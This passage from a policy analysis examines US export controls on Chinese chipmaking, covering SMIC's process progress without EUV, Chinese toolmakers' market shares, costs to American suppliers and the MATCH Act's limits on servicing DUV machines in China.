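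It is also unclear how much computing the second die does. Huawei describes the design as one circuit folded across two layers, but Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, reports that a teardown found mostly cache (fast memory) and input-output circuits on the lower die. AMD already sells processors with stacked cache. Huawei uses the new chip only in its most expensive Mate 90 models, which may mean that few of the finished stacks work.

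### Whether China can make 5 nm chips

McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that China still could not make 5 nm chips without EUV. The Kirin 9030, made with SMIC's N+3 process, reached the market at almost the same time. In December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported that N+3 was an extension of SMIC's 7 nm technology and remained well short of 5 nm at TSMC and Samsung, although many observers had suspected that the Kirin 9030 was a 5 nm chip. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements support this finding, since N+3's density is about 18% below the figure they give for TSMC's 5 nm process.

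McGuire was therefore right about the chips on sale, but the physics does not rule out a 5 nm-class chip made with immersion DUV. Ahmad and Wagner worked out what SMIC's next two processes might look like without EUV:

| Process | Status | Million transistors per mm² | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+3 | On sale since 2025 | 113 | TSMC N6 |
| N+4 | Projection | 138 | TSMC N5 |
| N+5 | Projection | 164 | Intel 18A, high-performance version |

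To reach the N+4 figure, SMIC would fit the wiring into shorter rows, bring the gates slightly closer together and use quadruple patterning on more layers. Ahmad and Wagner find each change plausible on its own, but think making them all together would be harder than moving from N+2 to N+3. N+5 would also need power connections on the back of the wafer, which requires grinding the wafer thin and aligning new features with those on the other side. Ahmad and Wagner expect SMIC to pay much more than its competitors for the same density. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Chinese-made immersion machines are entering mass production, but these use the same 193 nm light and would not remove these limits.

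If McGuire meant "cannot" as a forecast, the projections show that it was too strong. The EUV ban has delayed SMIC's 5 nm production and made it expensive, and may keep it uneconomical for products that compete on price. A government that wants some 5 nm chips for its own use, and will pay for the failures, can probably have them in a few years.

### What SMIC might have become

In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, argues that without the controls, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more, and Beijing would have increased its investment to match. He thinks SMIC would then probably have become a far larger maker of advanced AI chips than Samsung, Intel or anyone else except TSMC. Western companies would have invested less, because they would have expected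 Chinese competition to push down profits, as it has with older chips.

Some of this is easy to believe. SMIC had placed the order, and Liang's letter suggests its engineers were ready for the machine. China's spending on memory plants shows that it will keep funding large fabs through years of losses. Second place is also easier to reach than it sounds, since TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and Samsung and Intel make few.

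But Samsung and Intel also show that having EUV machines is not enough. They have used EUV for years, with far more experience of advanced chips than SMIC had in 2019, and TSMC still pulled ahead of them. SMIC would have had to master the machines faster than they did. Liang's record supports Miller's case, because Liang had previously helped Samsung jump from 28 nm to 14 nm, and his letter claims five generations of development at SMIC in about three years. But developing a process is easier than running it at a high yield.

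Miller's scenario also removes all the controls at once. SMIC needs American machines for etching, deposition and inspection, and it would have lost easy access to them when the United States put it on the Entity List in 2020. An EUV machine would have been much less useful without them, so the EUV ban alone cannot account for all the difference Miller describes.

The most doubtful assumption concerns customers. SMIC got Huawei's most advanced orders because American rules stopped TSMC from filling them. Without any controls, SMIC would have had better machines, but it would have had to compete for its biggest customer with TSMC, whose chips were better. SMIC would do best if Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC but let EUV machines go to China. It would then have both the tools and the kind of guaranteed customers that Japanese firms had in Baldwin and Krugman's simulation. Without either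 ban, second place for SMIC is possible but less likely than Miller suggests.

### Licences and older machines

Fuller disagrees about how much the controls achieved. He argues that loose American licensing directly allowed SMIC to make the Kirin 9000S. According to a source close to the equipment makers, BIS approved many licences after October 2022 with little regard for its own technical standards. Some of the machines SMIC ordered for its older fabs could plausibly be used only in its advanced fab in Shanghai. Outside dealers, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, also bought spare parts for the Shanghai fab, and one dealer was right next to SMIC's fab in Beijing.

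Fuller's evidence better explains how SMIC increased its output than how it developed the technology. Liang wrote in the letter, published days before SMIC went on the Entity List, that the 7 nm process was already developed, and SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips by the summer of 2022. Licences granted after October 2022 cannot explain the development of the process or the shipments that summer. They could explain how SMIC went from making a few chips to making enough for a popular phone, and the spare parts could explain why its machines kept running.

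He also predicted that strict licensing and a lack of servicing would eventually push SMIC back from 7 nm to 14 nm. SMIC instead advanced to N+3, but this does not refute his prediction because those conditions were never met. McGuire reports that allied engineers still work at SMIC's advanced fabs, and that China probably could not keep its immersion machines running without ASML.

Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in their American Enterprise Institute report *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, accept that the EUV ban has worked but argue that sales of older machines are undoing it. They report that Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion DUV sales in 2024, about 90 machines worth $5–7 billion. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's own network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, with more than half going to American companies. That spending would make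 the network the fourth-largest buyer in the world. These purchases help explain how Chinese fabs can absorb the lost throughput. If each wafer takes twice as many hours, they can buy twice as many machines. Fedasiuk and Torres therefore want to stop both the sale and the servicing of immersion machines that can make advanced chips.

Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, because the government told it to. A listing that names SMIC will matter less once several companies can run these processes.

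Miller and his critics are mostly measuring different things. The EUV ban limits the quality of SMIC's chips and raises the cost of each one. It does little to limit how many SMIC can make, as long as China can buy immersion lithography machines and Beijing will cover the expense.

### The gap in late 2026

SMIC is three process generations and about six years behind TSMC. Its best process belongs to the 7 nm generation, while TSMC has moved through 5 nm and 3 nm to 2 nm. The estimate in years comes from comparing when each company's chips appeared in phones. CSIS notes that Apple and Huawei were selling phones with TSMC's 7 nm chips in late 2018, and SMIC's equivalent came five years later, in 2023. Huawei had TSMC's 5 nm chips in 2020, and six years later SMIC has not matched them, so the lag at 5 nm is still growing.

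Miller gave a similar estimate in July 2025, putting the gap at five to six years, according to TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025). The investment research firm Bernstein puts Huawei's newest phone chip three years behind Apple's, down from four for the previous one, according to IT之家's *华为首款"韬定律逻辑折叠"芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). But Bernstein was comparing finished chips, and good design and stacking can make up for part of an older process. Investors seem to expect TSMC to stay ahead. Miller (2025) told the Senate in December 2025 that the stock market valued TSMC at over $1 trillion and SMIC at less than $100 billion, though the difference also reflects TSMC's much larger sales and profits.

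If Liang's timetable was accurate, SMIC was about to start trial production of 7 nm chips in early 2021, when TSMC was selling 5 nm chips. SMIC was then one generation behind in development and further behind in volume production. TSMC has since introduced two more generations, while SMIC has been improving its 7 nm process. Other controls and SMIC's own limits contributed to the stall, but it came at the point where the letter said SMIC would need EUV.

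## China's toolmakers since the October 2022 controls

SMIC still has no replacement for the EUV machine it could not buy, but it can choose Chinese suppliers for many of its other machines. Critics of denial think the controls helped to create those suppliers. A Chinese fab would rather buy the best machine on the market than help a local company improve a worse one, but if it cannot count on American deliveries, it has to help the local company, which learns from its orders. According to an essay in American Affairs, the October 2022 package added "rocket fuel" to Chinese toolmakers' efforts to get into the leading fabs. The essay predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will probably be able to run with half its tools made in China, even without government support. If so, denial reduces how long its own benefit lasts, which is n in the break-even condition.

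Chinese state media present much the same story as good news. China Daily's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* reports that in 2025, for the first time, three Chinese toolmakers ranked among the world's twenty largest. Some of the other successes it cites are tiny, such as a company that developed an early Chinese photoresist for DUV lithography and earned just over 10 million yuan ($1.44 million) from such resists in 2024.

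### Sales and market shares

Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, sells deposition, etching, cleaning and heat-treatment machines. Its revenue has risen from 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 to 27.14 billion (about $4 billion), according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. AMEC specialises in etching. By the end of June 2026, it had more than 8,800 process chambers (the sealed vessels that hold wafers during etching or coating) on over 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026).

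Sales can grow this fast without Chinese tools replacing foreign ones if customers are building enough fabs. The share of China's tool purchases that goes to Chinese makers is a better measure, but published estimates vary widely. For 2023, Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from CSIS, gives 9.6%, while *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, 2024), also from CSIS, gives 40%, up from 21% in 2022. For 2025, Bernstein's *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 21%, and Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts it at 23.2%. The China Semiconductor Industry Association's figure is 35%, according to TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026).

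The estimates may differ partly because some count machines and others count money. If a fab buys nine Chinese cleaning machines at $3 million each and one foreign lithography machine at $73 million, Chinese makers supply 90% of the machines but earn 27% of the money. The most credible figure for 2025 is a little over a fifth, because Bernstein and Yole separately reached nearly the same number, while the Chinese association was reporting on an official target of 30%.

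All the estimates show the share rising. In Yole's series, it almost tripled in four years, from 8% in 2021. CSIS's later article on localisation reports a steeper rise, from 10–15% before the controls to 35% in 2025. That probably overstates the change, since 35% is the association's figure and the earlier one may have been counted differently.

The gains vary a good deal by type of tool. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared Chinese companies' shares of world sales in 2019 and 2024, using revenue that toolmakers reported to TechInsights. Bernstein's estimates cover only the Chinese market.

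| Type of tool | World share, 2019 | World share, 2024 | Share in China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | about 2% | 11% | 31% |
| Etching and cleaning combined | under 3% | almost 9% | – |
| Deposition | 2% | 7% | 27% |
| Ion implanting | – | – | 13% |
| Inspection and measurement | – | – | 10% |
| Lithography | – | 4% at most | low single digits |

Even in their best categories, Chinese companies are weak in the most advanced tools. The most advanced chips need machines that deposit film one atomic layer at a time, and Chinese companies have less than 1% of world sales of these machines. Their sales of inspection tools in China grew by 63% in 2025, but from a very low base, and their sales of cleaning tools grew by only 8%. In lithography they gained almost nothing between 2019 and 2024.

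A rising world share also doesn't necessarily mean that a toolmaker is replacing foreign competitors. If the toolmaker sells only in China, its world share is its share of the Chinese market multiplied by China's share of world purchases. If it holds a constant 10% of the Chinese market while China's share of world purchases rises from 25% to 40%, its world share rises from 2.5% to 4%.

This effect cannot explain the largest jumps. Chinese companies' world share of planarisation tools, which polish wafers flat, rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, mostly because of one firm, Hwatsing. Piotech won nearly all of its share of the market for chemical vapour deposition tools, which lay down films, in the two years to 2024. Chinese fabs were clearly replacing some foreign tools soon after October 2022, whatever their reason.

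Winning customers has not made every Chinese toolmaker more profitable. ACM Research, which does most of its business through a Shanghai subsidiary, increased its revenue 15% to $901 million in 2025, but its operating margin fell from 19.3% to 12.1%. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* blames price competition among Chinese suppliers.

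### From announcement to volume use

A new tool goes from prototype to delivery, then months of testing in a customer's fab (validation), then volume production. Headlines often conflate these stages. Chinese etching, deposition, cleaning and furnace machines are in volume use, mostly for older chips. Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60% of the furnaces that SMIC uses for oxidation and diffusion on its 28 nm lines. At the more advanced 5 nm node, TSMC is validating an AMEC etching machine, according to TrendForce.

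Chinese lithography toolmakers have repeatedly fallen behind their announced schedules. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* recounts that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) announced in the summer of 2023 that it would start delivering a machine for 28 nm chips. On 30 July 2026, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* reported that a different company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, had delivered its first five immersion DUV machines for 28 nm chips.

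Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with seven billion yuan of registered capital. The company has no website. According to a source quoted in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), Aishengna took in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of a Huawei-backed toolmaker. It reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

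ASML makes about 130 immersion machines a year (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Chinese buyers bought about 90 of them in 2024, so 20 domestic machines would replace less than a quarter of that year's purchases, even if each were as productive as ASML's. The Straits Times' source said the domestic machines were still far from that level of productivity. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, stresses how hard it is to keep such a complex machine running around the clock for a year (quoted in Liu 2026, *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*). The domestic machines may also not align exposures accurately enough for the multi-patterning that 7 nm chips require.

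SMEE has since shown new lithography machines, both for making chips and for packaging them. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports the company's claims that more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking models come from China and that these models are moving into volume production. Neither claim establishes how many good wafers the machines produce in a customer's fab.

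EUV is at a much earlier stage. In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had built a prototype machine. Former ASML engineers reportedly built it in a secure Shenzhen laboratory with parts from older, second-hand ASML machines. It has made no working chips. A UBS analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* thinks Chinese lithography is about where ASML was in 2004.

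*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history as a base rate, a starting estimate taken from past cases. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but chipmakers began commercial production with EUV only in 2019. If the Chinese prototype of 2025 were comparable to ASML's 2006 tools, the same 13-year gap would put commercial use in 2038. Low and colleagues' own estimate is the late 2030s for EUV and the mid-2030s for domestic immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips on a large scale.

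One company's history is weak evidence, and Low and colleagues discuss reasons the dates could be earlier or later. Chinese engineers know which approach worked, and their government will pay for failures, so progress could be faster. But ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and China would have to match the most specialised of them. The forecast for immersion DUV machines came out a month before the reports on Aishengna. If 20 of Aishengna's machines run well in 2027, the forecast date of the mid-2030s will look too late. The deliveries have little bearing on when China will build EUV machines, which need a different light source and optics.

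### Two readings from one think tank

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly everywhere except in lithography, but this does not show that the controls caused the growth. CSIS has published two reports with opposite interpretations of much of the same evidence. Gregory Allen argues that substitution was already Chinese policy and that critics exaggerate what the controls added. Reinsch and colleagues argue that the controls drove Chinese buyers to "design out" American tools in favour of tools from China or other countries. RAND, a policy research organisation, paid for Allen's report, while two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the other. The toolmakers' commercial interest matters most where Reinsch and colleagues rely on what unnamed companies told them.

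Allen notes that in September 2015, a technical roadmap for the government's Made in China 2025 programme set targets for replacing foreign tools. Chinese companies were to supply half of the equipment for 90–32 nm processes before 2020 and 30% for 20–14 nm processes before 2025. The roadmap also called for a domestic immersion DUV machine before 2025 and an EUV machine before 2030. The national chip fund invested in AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

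China also came to dominate solar cells, and the machines for making them, without any American controls to provoke it. Allen therefore doubts that selling more chipmaking tools would have persuaded Beijing to stop promoting its own. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. Allen suggests the later controls may have contributed to the slowdown by making it harder for these companies to get American parts and expert help, which they could legally buy before October 2022. The controls gave Chinese toolmakers more willing customers but worse access to the inputs they needed, which is an important objection to the "rocket fuel" argument.

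Foreign toolmakers' sales in China also held up. The combined revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. ASML and the leading Japanese companies also did better in China than elsewhere.

Reinsch and colleagues accept that sales rose, but argue that American companies were getting a smaller share of a fast-growing market. In the first eight months of 2023, local toolmakers won 47% of the equipment tenders held by Chinese foundries. AMEC had 24% of the market for one type of etching machine in October 2022, and by August 2023 observers expected its share to reach 60%, while Lam's sales in China had dropped sharply. Some companies said that officials were telling Chinese fabs to buy most of their tools from an approved list of domestic suppliers, even if yields suffered.

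Suppliers from third countries gained too. Japan's exports of chipmaking tools and related equipment to China reached $3.32 billion in the first quarter of 2024, 82% more than a year earlier. One industry participant described a Japanese toolmaker that was removing American components and advertising its products as free of American jurisdiction. Fabs were also avoiding unrestricted American tools in case later rules covered them.

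Both reports treat fear of future controls as a motive for wanting domestic tools. Allen traces this fear to April 2018, when Washington cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American chips, and notes that YMTC began removing American technology the following year, before any significant controls applied to it. But Allen thinks critics confuse wanting a domestic tool with being able to make one. The two reports agree on the facts more than their conclusions suggest, and disagree mainly about how quickly Chinese toolmakers would have improved without the controls.

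### Subsidies and stockpiles

State support makes that question hard to answer, because it began before the controls and then grew. CSIS's article on localisation estimates that $150 billion of public money has gone into the Chinese chip industry since the government expanded its efforts in 2014 and 2015. A third phase of the national chip fund will add more than $47 billion. TrendForce (2026) reports that Beijing also wants Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of the tools for older processes by 2027. A fab may buy from Naura because it fears further US controls, because Beijing wants it to, or because the price is good, and the order alone doesn't show which.

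The same article counters that years of support before 2022 had achieved little because Chinese fabs did not want domestic tools. On this view, the controls created the demand that subsidies could not, which fits the timing of the gains in planarisation and deposition. But the subsidies may simply have needed several years to produce machines worth buying.

Stockpiling distorts the sales figures in the other direction. Chinese fabs expected tighter rules every year, so they bought foreign tools early. In mid-2024 the heads of ASML and of ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb what they had bought, which suggests that many machines were still waiting to be installed. Suppose a fab needs 10 foreign machines a year for four years but buys 20 in each of the first two. Foreign sales double and then stop, although the fab's needs never changed.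 If the fab has learned to use Chinese machines by then, the foreign sales may never return. Strong foreign sales up to 2024 are therefore only weak evidence that Chinese fabs weren't switching to Chinese tools.

Bernstein's figures for 2025 show signs of both. ASML's and KLA's revenue from China fell by high single-digit percentages, after growing by 32% and 28% a year respectively from 2018 to 2024. Bernstein attributes the fall to earlier stockpiling. Local competition can hardly explain it, because the two companies have few Chinese competitors.

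The figures for etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers do compete, support Reinsch and colleagues. From 2018 to 2024, revenue from China grew by 25% a year at Japan's Tokyo Electron, against 12% at Applied Materials and 15% at Lam, both American. Bernstein concludes that Chinese fabs prioritized replacing American tools over replacing all foreign ones. KLA is also American but grew faster than Tokyo Electron, so being American seems to have hurt toolmakers mainly where buyers had an alternative.

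The pattern changed in 2025, when Tokyo Electron's revenue from China fell by 20% and Applied Materials' by 12%, while Lam's rose by 36%. Bernstein thinks Lam gained because most of that year's new demand came from fabs making advanced logic, where Lam has a larger share, and because the controls do not cover most dry etching tools. Lam, an American company, was thus selling more to the part of the Chinese industry that the controls are meant to hold back.

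### What American toolmakers have lost

The most systematic evidence on costs comes from an April 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Matteo Crosignani and co-authors, which Reinsch and colleagues summarise. The study covered American companies that supplied Chinese firms on the US export control lists. After the government restricted those customers, the suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% relative to what general market movements would predict, and their revenue fell 8.6%.

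American suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not target, and less likely to take on new ones. Non-American companies selling to the restricted Chinese firms saw their revenue and profits rise. Some of these companies were themselves subject to American rules, which should have made a gain harder to detect. The House Select Committee similarly found that toolmakers from other countries substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as American controls tightened. McGuire wants the allies to match the American controls, while Reinsch and colleagues want Washington to stop adding controls its allies do not share.

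The 8.6% figure is an average across affected suppliers, not toolmakers alone. It is compatible with the growth in toolmakers' Chinese revenue, because some suppliers can lose sales while others profit from a rush of orders. Washington also chose which Chinese firms to restrict, so those firms' suppliers may have differed from other companies in ways that affected their later sales.

The effect on research spending is less certain. *Balancing the Ledger* and Reinsch and colleagues both warn that lost revenue will leave American companies less to invest in the next generation of tools. Suppose a toolmaker with $20 billion in revenue spends 12% of it on research (both figures are illustrative). If it lost 8.6% of its revenue and kept the same proportion, it would cut its research budget by about $206 million a year. But American toolmakers' revenue from China was still rising in 2024, so the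 research lost up to then was probably additional work that even faster growth would have funded. Such a loss is hard to measure, and neither report gives an estimate.

Foreign toolmakers also make up some of their lost Chinese sales in other countries. ASML's finance chief told analysts in July 2024 that the company plans around worldwide demand for wafers, whichever country makes them. If a Chinese fab cannot buy advanced tools, a fab in Taiwan or South Korea may buy them to fill the same orders. Allen concludes that the controls moved demand between countries without reducing it much overall. That would lower both the profit on lost sales (S) and the harm to research (D) in the break-even condition. It does not help an American company that loses a Chinese order to Tokyo Electron, because the fab still gets built in China.

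The clearest harm Allen finds is to American manufacturing. In 2016 the three big American toolmakers' sales in China were 1.1 times China's imports of such equipment from the United States. The ratio rose to 1.5 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2024, so by then no more than about a third of their Chinese sales were shipped from the United States. Early controls covered only goods shipped from the United States, and KLA's chief executive told investors in 2020 that they would affect tools made in California, though the company also had factories in Israel and Singapore. Some Chinese customers have since insisted that tools ship from outside the United States and that suppliers have no American citizens in the supply chain. Allen concludes that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits.

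### Data that could settle the argument

Reinsch and colleagues want the Commerce Department to survey American toolmakers on the tenders they win and lose in China, including those for older tools. Tender records would be the most useful evidence if they covered several years before and after October 2022 and separated tools that need a licence from those that do not. American and Japanese suppliers should have lost orders at similar rates if Beijing's targets caused the substitution, but American suppliers should have lost more, even on unrestricted tools, if the cause was fear of Washington. CSET's data cannot distinguish the two explanations because they do not record where each sale took place. Fabs' inventories would also help by showing how many foreign machines are in use and how many are in storage.

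On 15 April 2026, Representative Greg Stanton introduced H.R. 8287, the Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act, which would require a broader assessment of the controls. According to congress.wiki, the State Department would have 360 days from enactment to publish a quantitative report, working with the Commerce Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The report would have to list the existing controls, measure their effects on China's military, chip industry and AI and on American competitiveness, and assess whether China can get the same goods elsewhere. Sensitive material, which may well include the toolmakers' own sales records, could go in a classified annex.

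## The MATCH Act and the servicing of machines already in China

Chinese fabs still rely almost entirely on foreign lithography machines and on the engineers who keep them working. US rules have kept American engineers out of China's advanced fabs since October 2022, but Dutch and Japanese engineers still work there. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would press the Netherlands and Japan to match the American restrictions. If they did not, it would extend US law to their companies.

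### Where American and allied controls differ

According to McGuire, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict much the same advanced tools for the whole of China. But their countrywide rules leave out some immersion DUV machines, which only Dutch and Japanese companies make and without which China could not produce advanced chips. The allies also treat advanced fabs and Chinese toolmakers more leniently than the United States does:

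| What a Chinese company wants | From an American supplier | From a Dutch or Japanese supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Less precise immersion DUV machines | None made | Allowed, except at certain advanced fabs |
| Ordinary tools for an advanced fab | Blocked | Mostly allowed |
| Servicing at an advanced fab | Blocked | Mostly allowed |
| Parts for making Chinese tools | Blocked for most Chinese toolmakers | Allowed, unless designed for a tool restricted countrywide |

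The difference over parts weakens the American rules on Chinese toolmakers. The United States and Japan are the two largest suppliers of tool subsystems. Engineers often design tools to accept parts from competing suppliers, so a Chinese toolmaker that loses its American supplier can often switch to a Japanese one.

McGuire argues that American companies also lose business because of these gaps. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American firms could not freely supply, while their total revenue from China grew by 50%. Tokyo Electron competes directly with American toolmakers and probably took some of their orders. ASML did not, because no American company makes lithography machines. Its sales grew because Chinese fabs were buying many more of these machines, including 90 immersion machines in 2024, up from 15–20 a year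 in 2021 and 2022.

### What a fab loses without servicing

Chipmaking tools wear out with use. The laser in an immersion machine makes light by sending electrical discharges through a gas up to about 6,000 times a second, or more than 15 billion times a month if it ran without a break. Its electrodes and windows wear down, and engineers have to replace them. In an etching machine, the plasma that cuts the wafer also erodes the parts around it. A fab's own technicians do much of the routine work, but they depend on the tool's manufacturer for special parts, diagnostic software and the hardest repairs.

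If the manufacturer withdrew its support, a fab's production would probably change little in the first weeks, while it used up its spare parts. Over the following months, repairs would take longer and the machines would align exposures less accurately. Multi-patterning allows alignment errors of only a few nanometres, so the yield of 7 nm chips could fall while every machine was still running. The same machines might still make 28 nm chips quite well. Eventually the fab would have to strip some machines to repair others.

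How fast output fell would depend on how many machines Chinese engineers could keep running by themselves. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, puts the number of DUV machines in Chinese fabs at more than 300. Suppose that all 300 lost service at once and that a constant share of the remaining machines then failed for good each month (the rates are illustrative):

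| Machines lost each month | Still running after one year | Still running after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 282 | 266 |
| 3% | 208 | 144 |
| 10% | 85 | 24 |

Aishengna reportedly plans about 20 immersion machines for 2027. If they worked as well as ASML's, they would offset the first year's losses at the lowest rate, but less than a quarter of the losses at a rate of 3%.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the real rate. McGuire thinks that China "likely could not continue to operate" its DUV machines without ASML's servicing, and that a wider ban would probably degrade its advanced production. He thinks China may be able to keep making 7 nm chips for the foreseeable future if allied servicing continues. IO+ cites critics of the bill who think that freezing maintenance might not stop China's progress at all, because its chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the machines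 they have.

The closest thing to a test is the withdrawal of American engineers in 2022, after which SMIC kept its advanced fab running and moved to a denser process. This shows that a fab can survive losing some of its suppliers' support. But SMIC still had Dutch and Japanese engineers, and outside dealers were buying it spare parts. Engineers at China's own etching and deposition toolmakers also have relevant experience, but hardly anyone in China has comparable experience of immersion lithography. The evidence supports McGuire's "likely", but not a much stronger word.

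### What the bill would do

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. Senators including Democrat Chuck Schumer and Republican Pete Ricketts introduced a companion version. The House's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets up two kinds of restriction.

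One applies to particular tools anywhere in China. It covers equipment and parts that China does not make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The bill also names some tools outright:

- all immersion DUV machines, however accurately they align exposures;
- deposition and etching tools for through-silicon vias, the vertical wires in HBM;
- cryogenic etching machines, which work at very low temperatures and can cut the deep, narrow holes that NAND needs;
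- machines that deposit cobalt.

Sellers would need a licence to export or service any of these, and officials would have to refuse it. The only exception would be for existing foreign-owned fabs, such as Samsung's and SK hynix's memory plants in China.

The other restriction applies to particular facilities and covers almost everything they might buy, including ordinary tools and parts. It applies to every Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips and, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, to all facilities of CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, even those making older chips. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that lawmakers fear these companies buy equipment for older fabs and later move it to advanced ones. The House text adds Chinese toolmakers and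 any company with a joint venture or research agreement with the firms it covers. Read literally, it could cut off a fab whose only link to Huawei is a research contract.

The bill defines servicing broadly. Besides repairs and calibration, the definition covers remote troubleshooting, software updates, training, process adjustments and sharing good maintenance practice. A ban would therefore cut fabs off from their suppliers' experience as well as from repairs.

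The allies would have 150 days from enactment to adopt equivalent rules. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if allied governments were taking verifiable steps to comply. The Commerce Department would then have to apply the American restrictions to exports and servicing by companies from any country that had still not complied. The United States could lift these controls once the ally adopted its own, and would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules. The act would expire after five years.

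The bill covers foreign machines on the basis of the American technology inside them. It sets no minimum for American content, unlike the 25% rule that kept Washington from blocking SMIC's EUV order. It also covers machines containing any chip presumably designed or made with American technology. The foreign direct product rules of December 2024 are similar, but the bill lacks their blanket exemption for the Netherlands and Japan.

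Officials could also restrict the American parts that go into foreign machines. ASML gets many of its DUV light sources from Cymer, its San Diego subsidiary, and Washington could forbid their use in machines bound for China. Repairs done by a Dutch engineer in Shanghai are harder to control. McGuire suggests using General Prohibition 10, an existing American rule against servicing goods obtained or used in violation of export controls. BIS could declare that advanced Chinese fabs probably hold such goods, so that anyone servicing their tools would need a licence.

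### From the April bill to the defence bill

In June, Baumgartner proposed adding a milder version to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026) gives the allies 240 days, with one possible extension of 60. Officials would refuse export licences by default but could make exceptions. Servicing would need a licence, but the text is unclear about how strictly officials should judge applications. It no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, although any advanced fab they own would still be covered. Under the amendment's terms, nothing in it directs Washington to impose controls whose practical effect the allies do not match, which would reassure American toolmakers.

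The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. Both chambers released new versions on 8 December, though Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) notes that they had not settled all their differences. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the House text includes the MATCH Act and that the House could vote on it that week. McGuire told them that this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy.

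The bill was close to passing on 8 December. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought it was too broad and might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support for further restrictions on advanced chip technology.

### The case for countrywide controls

McGuire's first argument for countrywide controls is that they are easier to enforce. A rule that allows sales to one Chinese fab and bans them to another works only if officials know who owns each fab and what it makes. He reports that some unlisted fabs linked to Huawei are across the street from listed ones, and that several SMIC sites described as 28 nm plants seem to be working on finer processes. If a tool cannot legally go to any Chinese-owned fab, officials need only establish that it is going to China.

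In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP recommended stricter controls than those in the MATCH Act. They would apply countrywide to every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, the size used for all advanced chips. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, is one of the bill's sponsors and rejects the idea that continued sales will protect ASML's business. "Beijing will inevitably use these machines to build its own industry," he told *Het Financieele Dagblad*, adding that China would eventually push ASML out of the market. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in April that China could not make its own chips without foreign tools, and probably would not be able to for years.

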